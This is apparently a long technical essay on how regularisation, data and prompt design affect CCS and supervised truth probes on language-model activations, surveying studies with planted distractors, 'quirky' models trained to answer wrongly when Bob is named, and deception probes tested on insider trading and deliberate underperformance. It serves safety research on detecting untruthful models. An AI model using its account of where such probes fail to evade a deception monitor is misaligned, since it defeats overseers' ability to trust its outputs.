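### How much a decay of 0.01 does

According to a note in the replication, removing weight decay made the test loss much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat. It's not obvious how such a small decay could have this effect.

At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay, separately from the gradient update. With both set to 0.01, this shrinks each weight by 0.01% per step. After 1,000 steps, about 90% of the starting weight remains (0.9999^1000). A weight that grows at a steady rate throughout training loses only about 5%, because decay has less time to act on the later growth.

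This assumes one step per pass over the data. The coding walkthrough *Discovering Latent Knowledge Without Supervision*, which is based on the original code, sets the batch size to the whole training set, so 1,000 passes are 1,000 steps. But it uses a learning rate of 0.001, not the 0.01 given in the paper. The table shows how much these details matter.

| Learning rate | Decay | Steps | Starting weight that remains |
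|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 (ten batches per pass) | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 | Less than 0.01% |

A 10% difference in the length of θ changes the loss very little. If the probe that returned 0.99 and 0.95 had been trained without decay, and θ had been 10% longer, it would have returned about 0.994 and 0.963, and the loss would have risen from 1.79 to 1.84. Accuracy wouldn't have changed, because only the direction of θ affects a linear probe's answers.

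So if the replication used full batches, decay must have changed the direction of θ. This is possible because decay shrinks all the weights, and the gradient restores only those it keeps pushing up. But decay removes at most about 10% of θ in total, which by itself can turn θ by at most about 6 degrees. A larger change would require small early differences to grow during training, which might happen when many directions have almost the same loss.

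The replication may instead have used smaller batches, which would have made decay much stronger than this estimate. The drop in accuracy could also be partly due to chance, since the note gives no figures. Recording the length of θ with and without decay, and the angle between the two directions, would help distinguish these explanations.

### How a penalty turns the direction

A strong penalty does more than shorten θ. The clearest example comes from supervised probes, where the best direction has a simple formula. Let δ be the difference of class means, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which describes how the components vary together within each class. If both classes are normally distributed with the same Σ, the most accurate direction is Σ⁻¹δ. A penalty of strength λ on the squared length of the weights changes this to

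w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix. This is known as ridge regularisation.

Suppose there are two components with

Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and δ = (1, 0)

Only the first component differs between true and false texts, but the second is strongly correlated with the noise in the first, so subtracting it removes much of that noise. The inverse gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −0.9).

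The table shows the angle between the probe's direction and the mean difference, and the probe's accuracy with the best threshold. The last column gives the same probe's accuracy on new data in which the correlation has changed from 0.9 to −0.9.

| λ | Direction | Angle to δ | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 42° | 87% | 61% |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 24° | 79% | 64% |
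| 9 | (1, −0.09) | 5° | 71% | 68% |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 69% | 69% |

Without a penalty (λ = 0), the probe relies fully on the correlation, which helps as long as the correlation holds. As λ grows, the direction turns towards the difference of class means, which doesn't use the correlation. The best λ therefore depends on the data the probe will be used on. Tuning λ on data like the training set would give 0 here, while tuning it on the reversed data would give a very large value.

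CCS uses no labels, so a penalty can't turn its direction towards the difference of class means, δ, as it can with a supervised probe. The penalty instead favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, because a short weight vector θ is enough to produce confident answers there.

Suppose two features both separate every pair. With θ of length 1 and no bias, the first gives scores of ±1 and the second gives ±0.1. Without a penalty, lengthening θ can bring the loss as close to zero as we like for either feature. If we add 0.001 times the squared length of θ to the loss, the lowest total is about 0.01 for the first feature and 0.16 for the second. The penalty keeps θ too short for the second probe to give confident answers, so its probabilities stop at about 0.67 and 0.33.

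A stronger penalty helps if truth is the strong feature and noise the weak one. If the strong feature is a distractor, such as the random word in the film reviews, a stronger penalty does harm because it makes a weaker truth feature even harder to find. Increasing the penalty is therefore not always the cautious choice in CCS, although it usually is when labels determine the feature. Subtracting means and normalising within clusters should come first, because they change which feature is strong.

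### The scale of the activations

Smaller activations need a longer θ to give the same probabilities, so the same regularisation strength constrains the probe more. If the activations are ten times smaller, θ must be ten times longer, which makes a penalty on its squared length a hundred times larger.

*Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* notes that the released repository didn't normalise the variance by default, and that this "matters a lot" with even the slightest regularisation. When the code did rescale, it scaled the whole vector by a single number, so the penalty still favoured strong components.

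The paper's description of its normalisation is ambiguous. Burns and colleagues write that they divide activations by the average norm "times √d", where d is the number of components. This could mean dividing by the norm and then multiplying by √d, which for 1,024 components gives activations of length 32, with a typical component around 1. The literal reading is to divide by both, which gives activations of length 1/32. Because the two scales differ by a factor of 1,024, a penalty on the squared length of the probe's weights differs by a factor of about a million for the same outputs. Anyone reproducing the experiment should check the length of the activations before comparing penalty strengths.

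### Starting length and number of steps

Each run in the 2022 experiments starts from a random θ of length 1. For activations of length 32 with 1,024 components, this gives scores that are typically around ±1, so the probe starts out undecided. With activations ten times larger, the scores would be around ±10 and the probe would already be confident about most texts before training, in a random direction. (The bias is part of the same random vector, but with so many components it starts close to zero.)

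The starting length does little to restrain the final probe. Each of the 1,024 weights starts at around 0.03 in size, and the first AdamW step changes each one by about 0.01, however small its gradient. The starting direction matters more because it influences which of the many low-loss directions the run reaches.

The learning rate and the number of steps together limit the length of θ. At a learning rate of 0.01, each weight can move by roughly 10 in 1,000 steps, so θ can reach a length of about 320. At 0.001, the limit is about 32. Neither limit matters if the activations have length 32, but if they have length 1/32, a probe trained at 0.001 could never produce a score much above 1 in magnitude. Without a bias, its probabilities would stay between about 0.27 and 0.73, and the learning rate would restrain the probe far more than the weight decay does.

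Stopping training early can also affect the direction as a penalty does. In the ridge example, suppose we find w by plain gradient descent on ½w·Σw − δ·w, starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.01. The direction is 2 degrees from the mean difference after 10 steps, 20 degrees after 100, and 40 degrees after 1,000. Gradient descent learns the strong directions first and needs many more steps to use the fine correlation between the components. A CCS run that stops early won't end up near the mean difference, though, because it starts from a random vector and has no labels to move it there.

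Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on training probes recommends stopping when accuracy on a validation set levels off. CCS can't do this without labels, but it can stop when the loss on held-out pairs starts to rise. This would detect probes that are becoming confident and inconsistent on new questions. It might also stop training too early, since accuracy can keep improving while the CCS loss rises.

### Restarts

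Restarting ten times guards against an unlucky start. If one start in five leads to an accurate probe, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one. But restarting helps only if the accurate probe also has the lowest loss.

The accuracy of a single run can vary widely with its starting point. On EntailmentBank, with activations taken at the full stop, Schouten and Bloem report an average accuracy of 82% over 30 starting points, with a standard deviation of 16 points. On SNLI at the answer token, the standard deviation is 14 points. On the cities dataset it rounds to zero at both tokens, so restarting does not help there.

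Choosing the run with the lowest training loss works against regularisation because it selects the run that fits the training pairs most closely. Among runs that all separate the training pairs, this tends to be one whose weights have grown fastest. Choosing by the loss on held-out pairs would still need no labels and would penalise runs that have overfitted, but it wouldn't exclude a distractor that also appears in the held-out pairs.

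### Fewer input dimensions

Another way to limit a probe is to give it fewer inputs. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original components with a smaller set of directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. By the counting argument, a linear probe given 20 directions instead of 1,024 can reproduce only half of the labellings of 42 texts and almost none of the labellings of 1,200. If such a probe still reaches a low CCS loss, it is unlikely to have fitted an arbitrary labelling.

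The reduction could discard information about truth. Schouten and Bloem used Llama 2 7B to measure how accurately each principal component of the pair differences classifies statements. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the first five components.

| Dataset and token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, full stop | 56 | 52 | 56 | 94 | 55 |
| Cities, full stop | 51 | 97 | 58 | 46 | 59 |
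| Product reviews, full stop | 53 | 92 | 49 | 54 | 50 |
| SNLI, answer | 77 | 59 | 77 | 60 | 56 |
| COPA, answer | 54 | 71 | 52 | 60 | 50 |

Most of the information about comparisons is in the fourth component, so a researcher who kept only three would lose it. On SNLI, two components are equally accurate, so keeping only the first would probably reduce accuracy somewhat. These are components of the pair differences, and applying PCA to the activations themselves can give a different order.

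A milder reduction removes only the directions in which the training activations don't vary at all. There are many of these when a dataset has fewer texts than the activations have components. The weight θ has in these directions doesn't affect the training loss, but it adds noise to the predictions if the activations for new texts vary along them.

In their test of the two loss terms, Schouten and Bloem also trained probes on the full CCS loss with this reduction and a fixed length for θ, which prevents the weights from growing. Accuracy hardly changed:

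| Dataset | Ordinary CCS | Fixed length and reduced dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 |
| Product reviews | 93 | 94 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 87 |

CCS therefore doesn't need long weights to be accurate on these datasets. The result doesn't show that the restrictions prevent overfitting, because the reduced space can still express every labelling that the original one could, and there was little room for improvement. Repeating the test on EntailmentBank and SNLI, where ordinary CCS varies a lot between runs, would be more informative.

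Fixing the length also makes the confidence term favour high-variance directions more strongly, because training can then increase confidence only by changing θ's direction. The term already favours these directions markedly in ordinary training. When Schouten and Bloem trained on film reviews with the confidence term alone, the average cosine between θ and the first principal component was above 0.5.

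### More questions and more prompts

The replication recommends more data or more regularisation than the original paper used, and Burns called this a useful finding. More data constrains a probe without favouring small weights, because a feature that fits 100 questions by coincidence is unlikely to fit 10,000.

The walkthrough illustrates the opposite situation. It samples 100 product reviews and trains on 75 of them, with two texts per review and activations of 1,536 components. A linear probe can split those 150 texts into any two groups, so the training loss can't be used to tell which feature the probe has found. CCS still answered 21 of the 25 test questions correctly (84%), and a supervised logistic regression answered 23 (92%). With so few questions, that difference is too small to show that either method is better.

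Burns and colleagues tested small training sets more systematically. They trained CCS on 1, 2, 4 and more pairs in a single wording, repeated each size with 32 random samples, and tested on all wordings. Accuracy improved with more pairs, but it was often good with very few and sometimes with just one. Results varied a lot between datasets. They must have computed the means from more texts than the training pairs in the single-pair case, because subtracting a lone pair's means would leave only zeros. They also chose the training wording with the highest zero-shot accuracy, and measuring that accuracy requires labels.

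These results support Burns's view that accuracy doesn't depend on a meaningful loss. A single pair can't rule out any feature, so CCS succeeds with one only when truth already accounts for much of the difference between the two texts. More questions help only a little then, but they are needed to rule out other features when truth accounts for less of the difference.

Extra wordings of the same questions make it harder for a probe to rely on a quirk of one phrasing, but they don't add new facts. EleutherAI compares paraphrases to the altered copies of pictures used to train image classifiers, where penalising changes in the prediction can improve accuracy. The invariance term in VINC-S was based on this reasoning, but it had only small effects. Paraphrases also can't rule out features that stay the same however the question is worded, such as what most people believe.

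If wordings of the same question appear in both the training and test sets, the test loss will look better than it should, so the split has to be by question. The means used for normalisation should also be computed after the split. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* criticises the original CCS code for normalising first, which lets the test activations influence the training data.

### Penalties in recent supervised probes

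Recent work on supervised probes, mostly for detecting deception, gives some idea of reasonable penalty strengths. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) built on a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), a linear classifier trained on simple factual statements that the model processes under an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The Goldowsky-Dill probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on examples of insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

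Natarajan and colleagues scaled each component of Gemma 2 9B's activations to mean zero and variance one, then trained logistic regressions with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. A strength of λ = 1 worked best in a sweep of 2,000 probes, which they scored on examples from three deception datasets rather than on the factual statements used for training. The reversed correlation in the ridge example shows why this kind of test suits a probe that has to work on new material.

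In the sweep, the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. The instructions explained a similar share, 71.0%, on Llama 3.3 70B. Natarajan and colleagues don't list a share for the penalty, so the sweep doesn't establish whether λ = 1 was much better than the alternatives. But it suggests that working on the training texts will often improve performance more than tuning the classifier.

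*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) chose the penalty separately for each model, layer and dataset using three-fold cross-validation, which trains on two thirds of the training data and tests on the remaining third, in rotation. In the scikit-learn software library, which the paper used, C sets the penalty, and a smaller C means a stronger one. The paper tried C values of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and kept the one with the highest AUROC.

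The effect of C also depends on the number of texts, because scikit-learn sums the loss over all texts instead of averaging it. With 1,000 texts, C = 0.01 corresponds to λ = 0.1 on the average loss, and C = 10 to λ = 0.0001. With 10,000 texts, the same values of C give penalties ten times weaker. Published values of C are therefore comparable only between datasets of similar size and activation scale.

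Selecting C automatically by cross-validation would hide any sensitivity to the penalty, so the paper is wrong to cite it as evidence that its results aren't sensitive. Its better evidence is that an unpenalised logistic regression on 20 or more principal components, though restrained in a quite different way, did about as well as the penalised probe on all components. But the AUROC was at least 0.998 at every model size, so these tasks were probably too easy to reveal a difference.

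The same paper regularised its multilayer probe, which had 256 hidden units, by using a dropout rate of 0.3 and limiting training to 50 passes over the data. Training stopped earlier if the validation AUROC had not improved for five passes. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the texts, so this rule doesn't prevent its probabilities from becoming too extreme.

These choices don't transfer directly to CCS. A researcher training a supervised probe can try several penalties and keep the one with the best validation score. In CCS, changing the penalty may change which feature the probe finds, and the researcher can't tell from the loss whether the new feature is truth.

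A search found no published sweeps of weight decay in CCS. Fry and colleagues trained all their probes for 1,000 passes at a learning rate of 0.01, and the grid search they describe varied a setting in the loss function, not weight decay. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements generated by language models, still runs CCS with a decay of 0.01, 1,000 passes and ten restarts. Its learning rate is 0.001, so with full batches the decay shrinks the starting weights by only about 1%.

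We would learn little from a sweep that varied the weight decay only slightly around 0.01, because with 1,000 full-batch steps at a learning rate of 0.01, decay starts to have a substantial effect only at around 0.1. By 1, it erases the starting weights.

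## Checking which feature the probe recovered

Accuracy on ordinary questions can't show that a probe tracks truth, because other features coincide with truth on those questions. If a film review is clearly positive, "positive" is the true answer, the answer most readers would give, and probably the word a language model would predict next. A probe that tracks any of these would be equally accurate. Researchers tell them apart by using questions on which truth and another feature correspond to different answers, and scoring the probe against both.

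### Two scores for one probe

Suppose a researcher plants a rival feature in the texts at random, so that it agrees with truth on half the questions. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four probes that each follow a simple rule perfectly.

| The probe answers "Yes" when | Accuracy on truth | Accuracy on the planted feature |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" is true | 100 | 50 |
| The planted feature is present | 50 | 100 |
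| Both hold | 75 | 75 |
| Exactly one holds | 50 | 50 |

The last two rows are easy to misread. A probe that follows a mixture of two features may have 75% accuracy on truth and look like a noisy truth probe. A low CCS loss would show that a probe with 50% on both scores had found some consistent feature, even though it may seem to have learned nothing.

### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues planted features in the inputs of three language models: Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a T5 model with further training to follow instructions. They compared five methods:

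- CCS with a linear probe
- the top principal component of the pair differences
- k-means, a clustering algorithm that here splits the pair differences into two groups
- a linear probe with random, untrained weights, as a floor
- logistic regression with labels, as a ceiling

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with 50 random seeds. They trained the CCS probes for 1,000 full-batch steps on the symmetrised loss, without weight decay. For a given model and set of texts, these probes differed only in their starting weights. Farquhar and colleagues report all 50 runs, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the lowest-loss run out of ten.

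On Chinchilla, the label-free methods accurately predicted the sentiment of ordinary film reviews. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added to the end of each text, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and the top component and k-means predicted the word instead. A substantial number of CCS seeds predicted the word with 100% accuracy. The other seeds didn't, but they hadn't found truth either, since their accuracy on sentiment was at chance.

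When the questions were about the topic of an encyclopedia text, a probe could recover either truth or the word ("Banana" or "Shed"). In Chinchilla's activations, the top component separated right answers from wrong ones and the second separated "Banana" from "Shed", so the top-component method and k-means answered the questions well. CCS found either truth or the word, depending only on the random seed.

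T5-11B gave similar results to Chinchilla on film reviews and BoolQ, though with lower accuracy. On topics, all its label-free probes were near chance, but logistic regression solved the task, so the information was present in linear form but apparently not prominent enough for the label-free methods to find. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant to the added words, but its CCS probes still gave different results depending on the random seed.

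### How the starting weights can decide

For example, suppose normalised activations have two components. The first is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. The second is 1 or −1 depending on the planted feature. Both components change sign between the two texts in a pair, and they are equal in half of the pairs.

Training starts from θ = (0.6, 0.4), with no bias. The two texts in a pair score 1.0 and −1.0 when the features agree, but only 0.2 and −0.2 when they disagree. The probabilities in every pair add up to 1, so only the confidence loss matters, and its slope is about twice as steep at 0.2 as at 1.0. Pairs whose features disagree therefore have more influence on training. Their scores move away from zero if the first weight grows and the second shrinks, so training turns θ towards (1, 0), the truth direction.

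From θ = (0.4, 0.6), the same reasoning leads to (0, 1), the planted feature. Both runs follow the same loss curve, so we can't distinguish them by their loss.

If the planted component is ±3 instead of ±1, the probe recovers truth only when truth's initial weight is more than three times the planted feature's, which happens for about one random start in five. Taking the top component would recover the planted feature every time, as would difference-relative contrast (DRC), the eigenvector method of Schouten and Bloem. Removing the dependence on the seed makes the result repeatable, but it helps recover truth only if truth is the stronger feature, as it was for Chinchilla on topics.

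The usual settings wouldn't help much in this example. Moderate weight decay shrinks both weights by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is larger. Restarting ten times would almost certainly produce at least one probe for the planted feature, and that probe would have the lowest loss because the same weight gives it scores three times as large. Keeping the lowest-loss run would therefore almost always select the planted feature, whereas a single run occasionally finds the right one.

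The example leaves out most of what happens in a real model, including what the other film-review seeds found. But the experiments show that architecture, loss and data together don't determine which feature a probe finds. If a design has an even chance of finding truth, two runs of it will find different features half the time. Comparing one linear probe with one multilayer probe could therefore show a large difference that the hidden layer didn't cause.

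Farquhar and colleagues didn't test multilayer CCS probes or other weight decay values, so their results don't show whether adding a hidden layer would make the outcome vary more or less between seeds. It could vary more because a hidden layer adds many more random starting weights, or less because a layer with many units starts with some that respond to each feature.

### A character's stated opinion

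A second experiment used a more realistic distractor than randomly adding "banana" to the end of the text. The prompt describes Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies. After the review comes the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The text ends with the question "What do you think?" followed by one of the two labels.

On Chinchilla, all the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. CCS no longer found different features depending on the seed, presumably because her opinion was so prominent that almost any initialisation led to it. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem at every layer of Chinchilla that they tested, so choosing another layer wouldn't have solved it.

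A single mention of Alice's view had too little effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, so the main test on this model used five, such as "She says it's clearly positive". Even then, CCS did not recover her view with some seeds. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning made the model more robust. If so, further training of the language model can change what a probe finds even when the probe's design stays the same.

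These probes may not have found anything like a belief. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, Alice's sentence and the final label use the same two words, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the words match. Having Alice express her view in different words, such as "Alice would happily watch it again", would help to show whether the probes detect something like a belief or only matching words.

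### A character's implied opinion

The third experiment uses topic questions, half of them about companies. In three worked examples, Alice answers correctly about other topics but wrongly about companies, with the explanation that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids the word "company". Her view of the fourth text is never stated, and the two halves of the pair complete the sentence 'Alice says "Choice …"' with 1 or 2.

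A probe that tracks truth should be accurate on all topics, while one that tracks Alice's answers should be wrong about companies and accurate on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues fixed the sign of each probe using only the questions on other topics, because choosing the better sign on the company questions would have made a probe that was consistently wrong about companies look accurate.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers about companies, and the rest were mostly correct. All the probes were fairly accurate on other topics, so the failure was specific to companies. The top component and k-means stayed accurate on companies. If truth was the stronger feature here, these results fit the two-component example, in which CCS can still find the weaker feature from some initialisations.

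Matching words can't explain this result, but the probes may have tracked how well the answer fits the text rather than what Alice believes. The text is about what Alice says, so her wrong answer is also the most likely continuation.

The other models behaved differently. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate on all topics. On T5-11B, CCS scored much higher on companies than on other topics (about 60%), whether or not the prompt described Alice's politics. The researchers conclude that these probes had mostly learned to detect whether a text was about a company, a third feature that nobody had planted.

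### Changing only the instructions

The fourth experiment compares three prompts without adding a rival feature. Its questions come from TruthfulQA and invite common misconceptions. The default prompt asks only whether an answer is true. The "literal" prompt begins with instructions to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt attributes the same instructions to a Professor Smith.

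On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with either of the other prompts, especially for the top component and k-means. The differences were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an instruction to read questions literally shouldn't matter if the methods detected truth or knowledge.

This is their weakest argument, because instructions can change the activations themselves. A method for finding truth could succeed with one prompt and fail with another because the model represents truth more clearly in one case. Poulis and colleagues found direct evidence that instructions matter, using supervised probes on Llama-3.1-8B to compare bare statements with statements that follow the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the truth directions for these two formats were almost perpendicular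 in the early and middle layers. Directions from differently worded instructions were much more similar to each other.

Prompt sensitivity therefore shows that a direction fitted under one prompt may not work under another, but it can't show that the probe has missed truth. Without labels, there is also no principled way to choose the prompt.

### Where truth directions stop working

A supervised probe can also pass one test and fail harder ones. Poulis and colleagues built tasks of increasing difficulty from the same facts about cities. The easiest task requires one fact. Harder ones require counting cities in a list, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The hardest requires counting the cities in each of two countries from a list of six. They also used arithmetic with one, two or three operations.

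At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation arithmetic transferred well to facts about cities, negated facts and pairs of facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96. This is good evidence for a shared feature, since statements about arithmetic and cities have little in common on the surface.

Counting was much harder. A probe trained on lists of two cities began to do worse on lists of three, and its AUROC was only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the count was right, but mostly not along the direction that worked for two cities. With two cities, the model can compare the facts directly instead of counting. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three.

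Poulis and colleagues used linear probes with a single weight decay of 0.1, and say they can't rule out a nonlinear encoding. A multilayer probe might improve on 0.82, but its hidden layer might do some of the counting itself. They also didn't measure how well the models answer these questions, so part of the failure may be due to the models not knowing the answers. The harder statements are also longer, so it is difficult to separate the effect of counting from that of length.

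### Models with trained-in errors

Mallen and colleagues trained errors into the models rather than planting words or opinions in the input. Their 96 "quirky" models, built from eight base models and 12 tasks, answer wrongly when the prompt names Bob and correctly when it names Alice.

Bob makes systematic errors. On addition problems, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. When asked whether a second sentence follows from a first, he judges by whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never". So in Bob's prompts, the output the model is trained to give differs from the truth in a known way.

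The main test trains a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and applies it to the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. Mallen and colleagues report the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is an AUROC of 0.53 on average, from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling is 0.87, from a probe trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt. A share of 0.54 of the gap between them therefore corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71.

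| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | |
| Difference of class means on contrast pairs | 0.72 | |
| Difference of class means on single texts | 0.69 | |
| Logistic regression on single texts | 0.68 | |
| Linear discriminant analysis on single texts | 0.60 | |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Top principal component | 0.54 | 0.36 |

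All seven probes are linear, so the ranking compares ways of choosing a direction rather than architectures, but it gives some information about regularisation. Linear discriminant analysis uses the direction Σ⁻¹δ from the ridge example, which relies fully on correlations between components. The difference of class means, δ, ignores those correlations and did better on the new questions, as we would expect from the example if the correlations had changed. However, the gap is only about 0.03 in AUROC, and logistic regression used one fixed penalty (0.001), so we can't tell how much tuning the penalty would have helped.

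The last column matters most for CCS, whose share fell from 0.54 to 0.15 when it was trained on all questions. This training set adds Bob's prompts and the hard questions, which should help a method that needs no labels. The probe's sign doesn't explain the drop, because Mallen and colleagues chose it using the correct answers in this setting. The drop is probably because Bob's prompts add features that CCS can learn instead of truth, such as his answers or the difference between the two characters.

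Burns advises adding the questions of interest to the training set, but doing so may cause the probe to recover a different feature.

Encouragingly, CCS and the top component rarely reproduced Bob's wrong answers when trained only on Alice's questions, and probes that did well on her questions tended to do well on Bob's. Supervised probes on late layers were less predictable and sometimes reproduced the model's output. To avoid this, Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer whose AUROC on validation questions exceeded chance by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. They suggest looking for a supervised probe that, like CCS, tends to ignore the character.

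They also varied the question wording for one base model, Mistral 7B. The table again shows the share of the gap recovered after training on Alice's easy questions.

| Probe | One template | At least ten templates | The same templates, each ending in one standard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| CCS | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| Top principal component | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

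Extra wordings made both label-free probes useless here, although they should act as regularisation. The supervised probe still worked. Differences between templates may have been more prominent in the activations than truth. Ending every text with the same question ("Is the statement factually correct?") restored most or all of the lost performance, which suggests that varied wording is safer when the end of the text, where the probe reads the activation, stays the same. This result comes from only one base model, so it needs further testing before it can be treated as a rule.

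### Three challenges for label-free methods

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argued in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test sets are too easy, because truth is often the most prominent feature, right and wrong answers are balanced, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that break each of these conditions and ran them on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

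| Dataset | Difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) with an added feature | A professor's answer, extra punctuation or a change of tense marks one of two solutions at random | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy with the professor, and changed by under 5 with punctuation and under 2 with tense |
| Political statements (LIAR) | Political leaning competes with factual correctness | All methods except ensembles of principal components followed political leaning |
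| Comments on news articles (Civil Comments) | Toxicity competes with sexual explicitness | All methods except one based on prompting followed toxicity about as much or more |
| School mathematics, unbalanced | Between 0% and 100% of the training solutions are correct | CCS did as well or better with only wrong solutions, but much worse with only correct ones |
| Computer commands (Ctrl-Z) | 99% or 100% of the training sequences are safe | No method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, except a probe trained with labels on an easier task |
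| Mathematics mixed with political opinions | The opinions have no correct answer | Methods were about as confident on opinions as on mathematics |

The LIAR result is more worrying than the random-word result because nobody added the distractor, political leaning. The methods agreed more with the labels for political leaning than with those for factual correctness when the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, and nearly all of them still did when the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct.

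The mathematics results with unbalanced training sets are puzzling. If every training solution is wrong, subtracting the mean of each half should remove the truth component, as it did in the earlier example where "Yes" was right for every question. CCS may still have worked because the model represented some wrong solutions as more plausible than others, leaving some variation along the truth direction. But the same should apply to a training set of only correct solutions, where CCS did much worse. The effect of imbalance is therefore hard to predict.

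For the mixture of mathematics and opinions, Canavan and colleagues measure relative confidence, which is half the variance of the mathematics scores divided by the variance of an equal mix of both sets. If the mathematics scores are 1 and −1 in equal numbers, relative confidence is 1 when all opinions score 0, 0.5 when they also score 1 and −1 in equal numbers, and 0.33 when they all score 2. In the last case, the probe scores the opinions by the kind of text they are rather than by what they claim. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but none of those without labels for these questions reached a relative confidence of 0.6, and CCS mainly separated the mathematics from the opinions.

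Two proposed remedies helped only partly. One trains a probe on the CCS loss plus a supervised loss on easy labelled questions, here comparisons of numbers. The labelled questions act as regularisation because they penalise any direction that fails on them, but they can't exclude a rival feature that also gives the right answers about numbers.

The other remedy combines up to 256 probes, either random ones or principal components, and weights them by their agreement with each other or by their performance on the easy questions. A weighted sum of linear scores is also linear, so the ensemble is no more flexible than a single linear probe and differs only in the method for choosing its direction. Ensembles of principal components could avoid recovering political leaning on LIAR because they didn't depend on the strongest component alone.

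Cluster normalisation did not appreciably help on the mathematics questions with the professor, even though it had worked well with random words. This may be because the professor gives a different number for each question, so the texts don't fall into a few clusters as the "Banana" and "Shed" texts do. Canavan and colleagues tested only linear probes, on the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified mathematics questions. They compared different objectives but not different penalties or hidden layers.

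### Consistency across reversed statements

All these tests need labels to score the probe. Polarity-aware CCS, from Sadiekh and colleagues, adds checks that are mostly about the probe's agreement with itself. It pairs a safe statement with a harmful one that contradicts it and adds "Yes" and "No" to each, which gives four probabilities. Write s+ and s− for the safe statement and h+ and h− for the harmful one. A consistent probe should treat "safe, Yes" like "harmful, No", and "safe, No" like "harmful, Yes". The two measures are

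polar consistency = ½[(s+ − h−)² + (s− − h+)²] × sign(s+ − h+) × sign(h− − s−)

contradiction index = s+ × h+ + s− × h−

Polar consistency should be close to zero and becomes negative if the probe prefers one statement with "Yes" and the other with "No". The contradiction index is high if the probe accepts or rejects both statements. The first two rows of the table are illustrations from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the third follows from the formulas.

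| Probe | s+ | s− | h+ | h− | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Always returns 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The probes were linear, and each of the two datasets had about 620 statement pairs. In one dataset, the two statements in a pair always differ by a "not". The other also includes pairs whose statements oppose each other in different words. On the larger models, polar consistency differed by only 0.030 between the datasets, and the contradiction index by only 0.073.

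As a control, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the measures by 0.274 and 0.322. Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to the meaning of the negation and not to surface patterns. But removing "not" would also affect a probe that only detects the word. A probe that returns 1 when a text has either "not" or "No", but not both, and 0 otherwise would be perfectly consistent by both measures, as would one with the outputs reversed. Only its accuracy would reveal the problem. About half of the safe statements and half of the harmful ones contain "not", so the probe would classify only about 53% of them correctly. The analysis requires a minimum accuracy of 62.5%, which excludes this probe, but checking accuracy requires labels.

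In layers with at least 75% accuracy, the median contradiction index was 0.41, not far below the 0.50 of a probe that always returns 0.5. The index alone can't distinguish low confidence from contradiction. A probe would score 0.41 if it gave probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.29 to the two statements in every pair, but also if it gave only probabilities of 0 or 1 and assigned both statements the same value in 41% of pairs.

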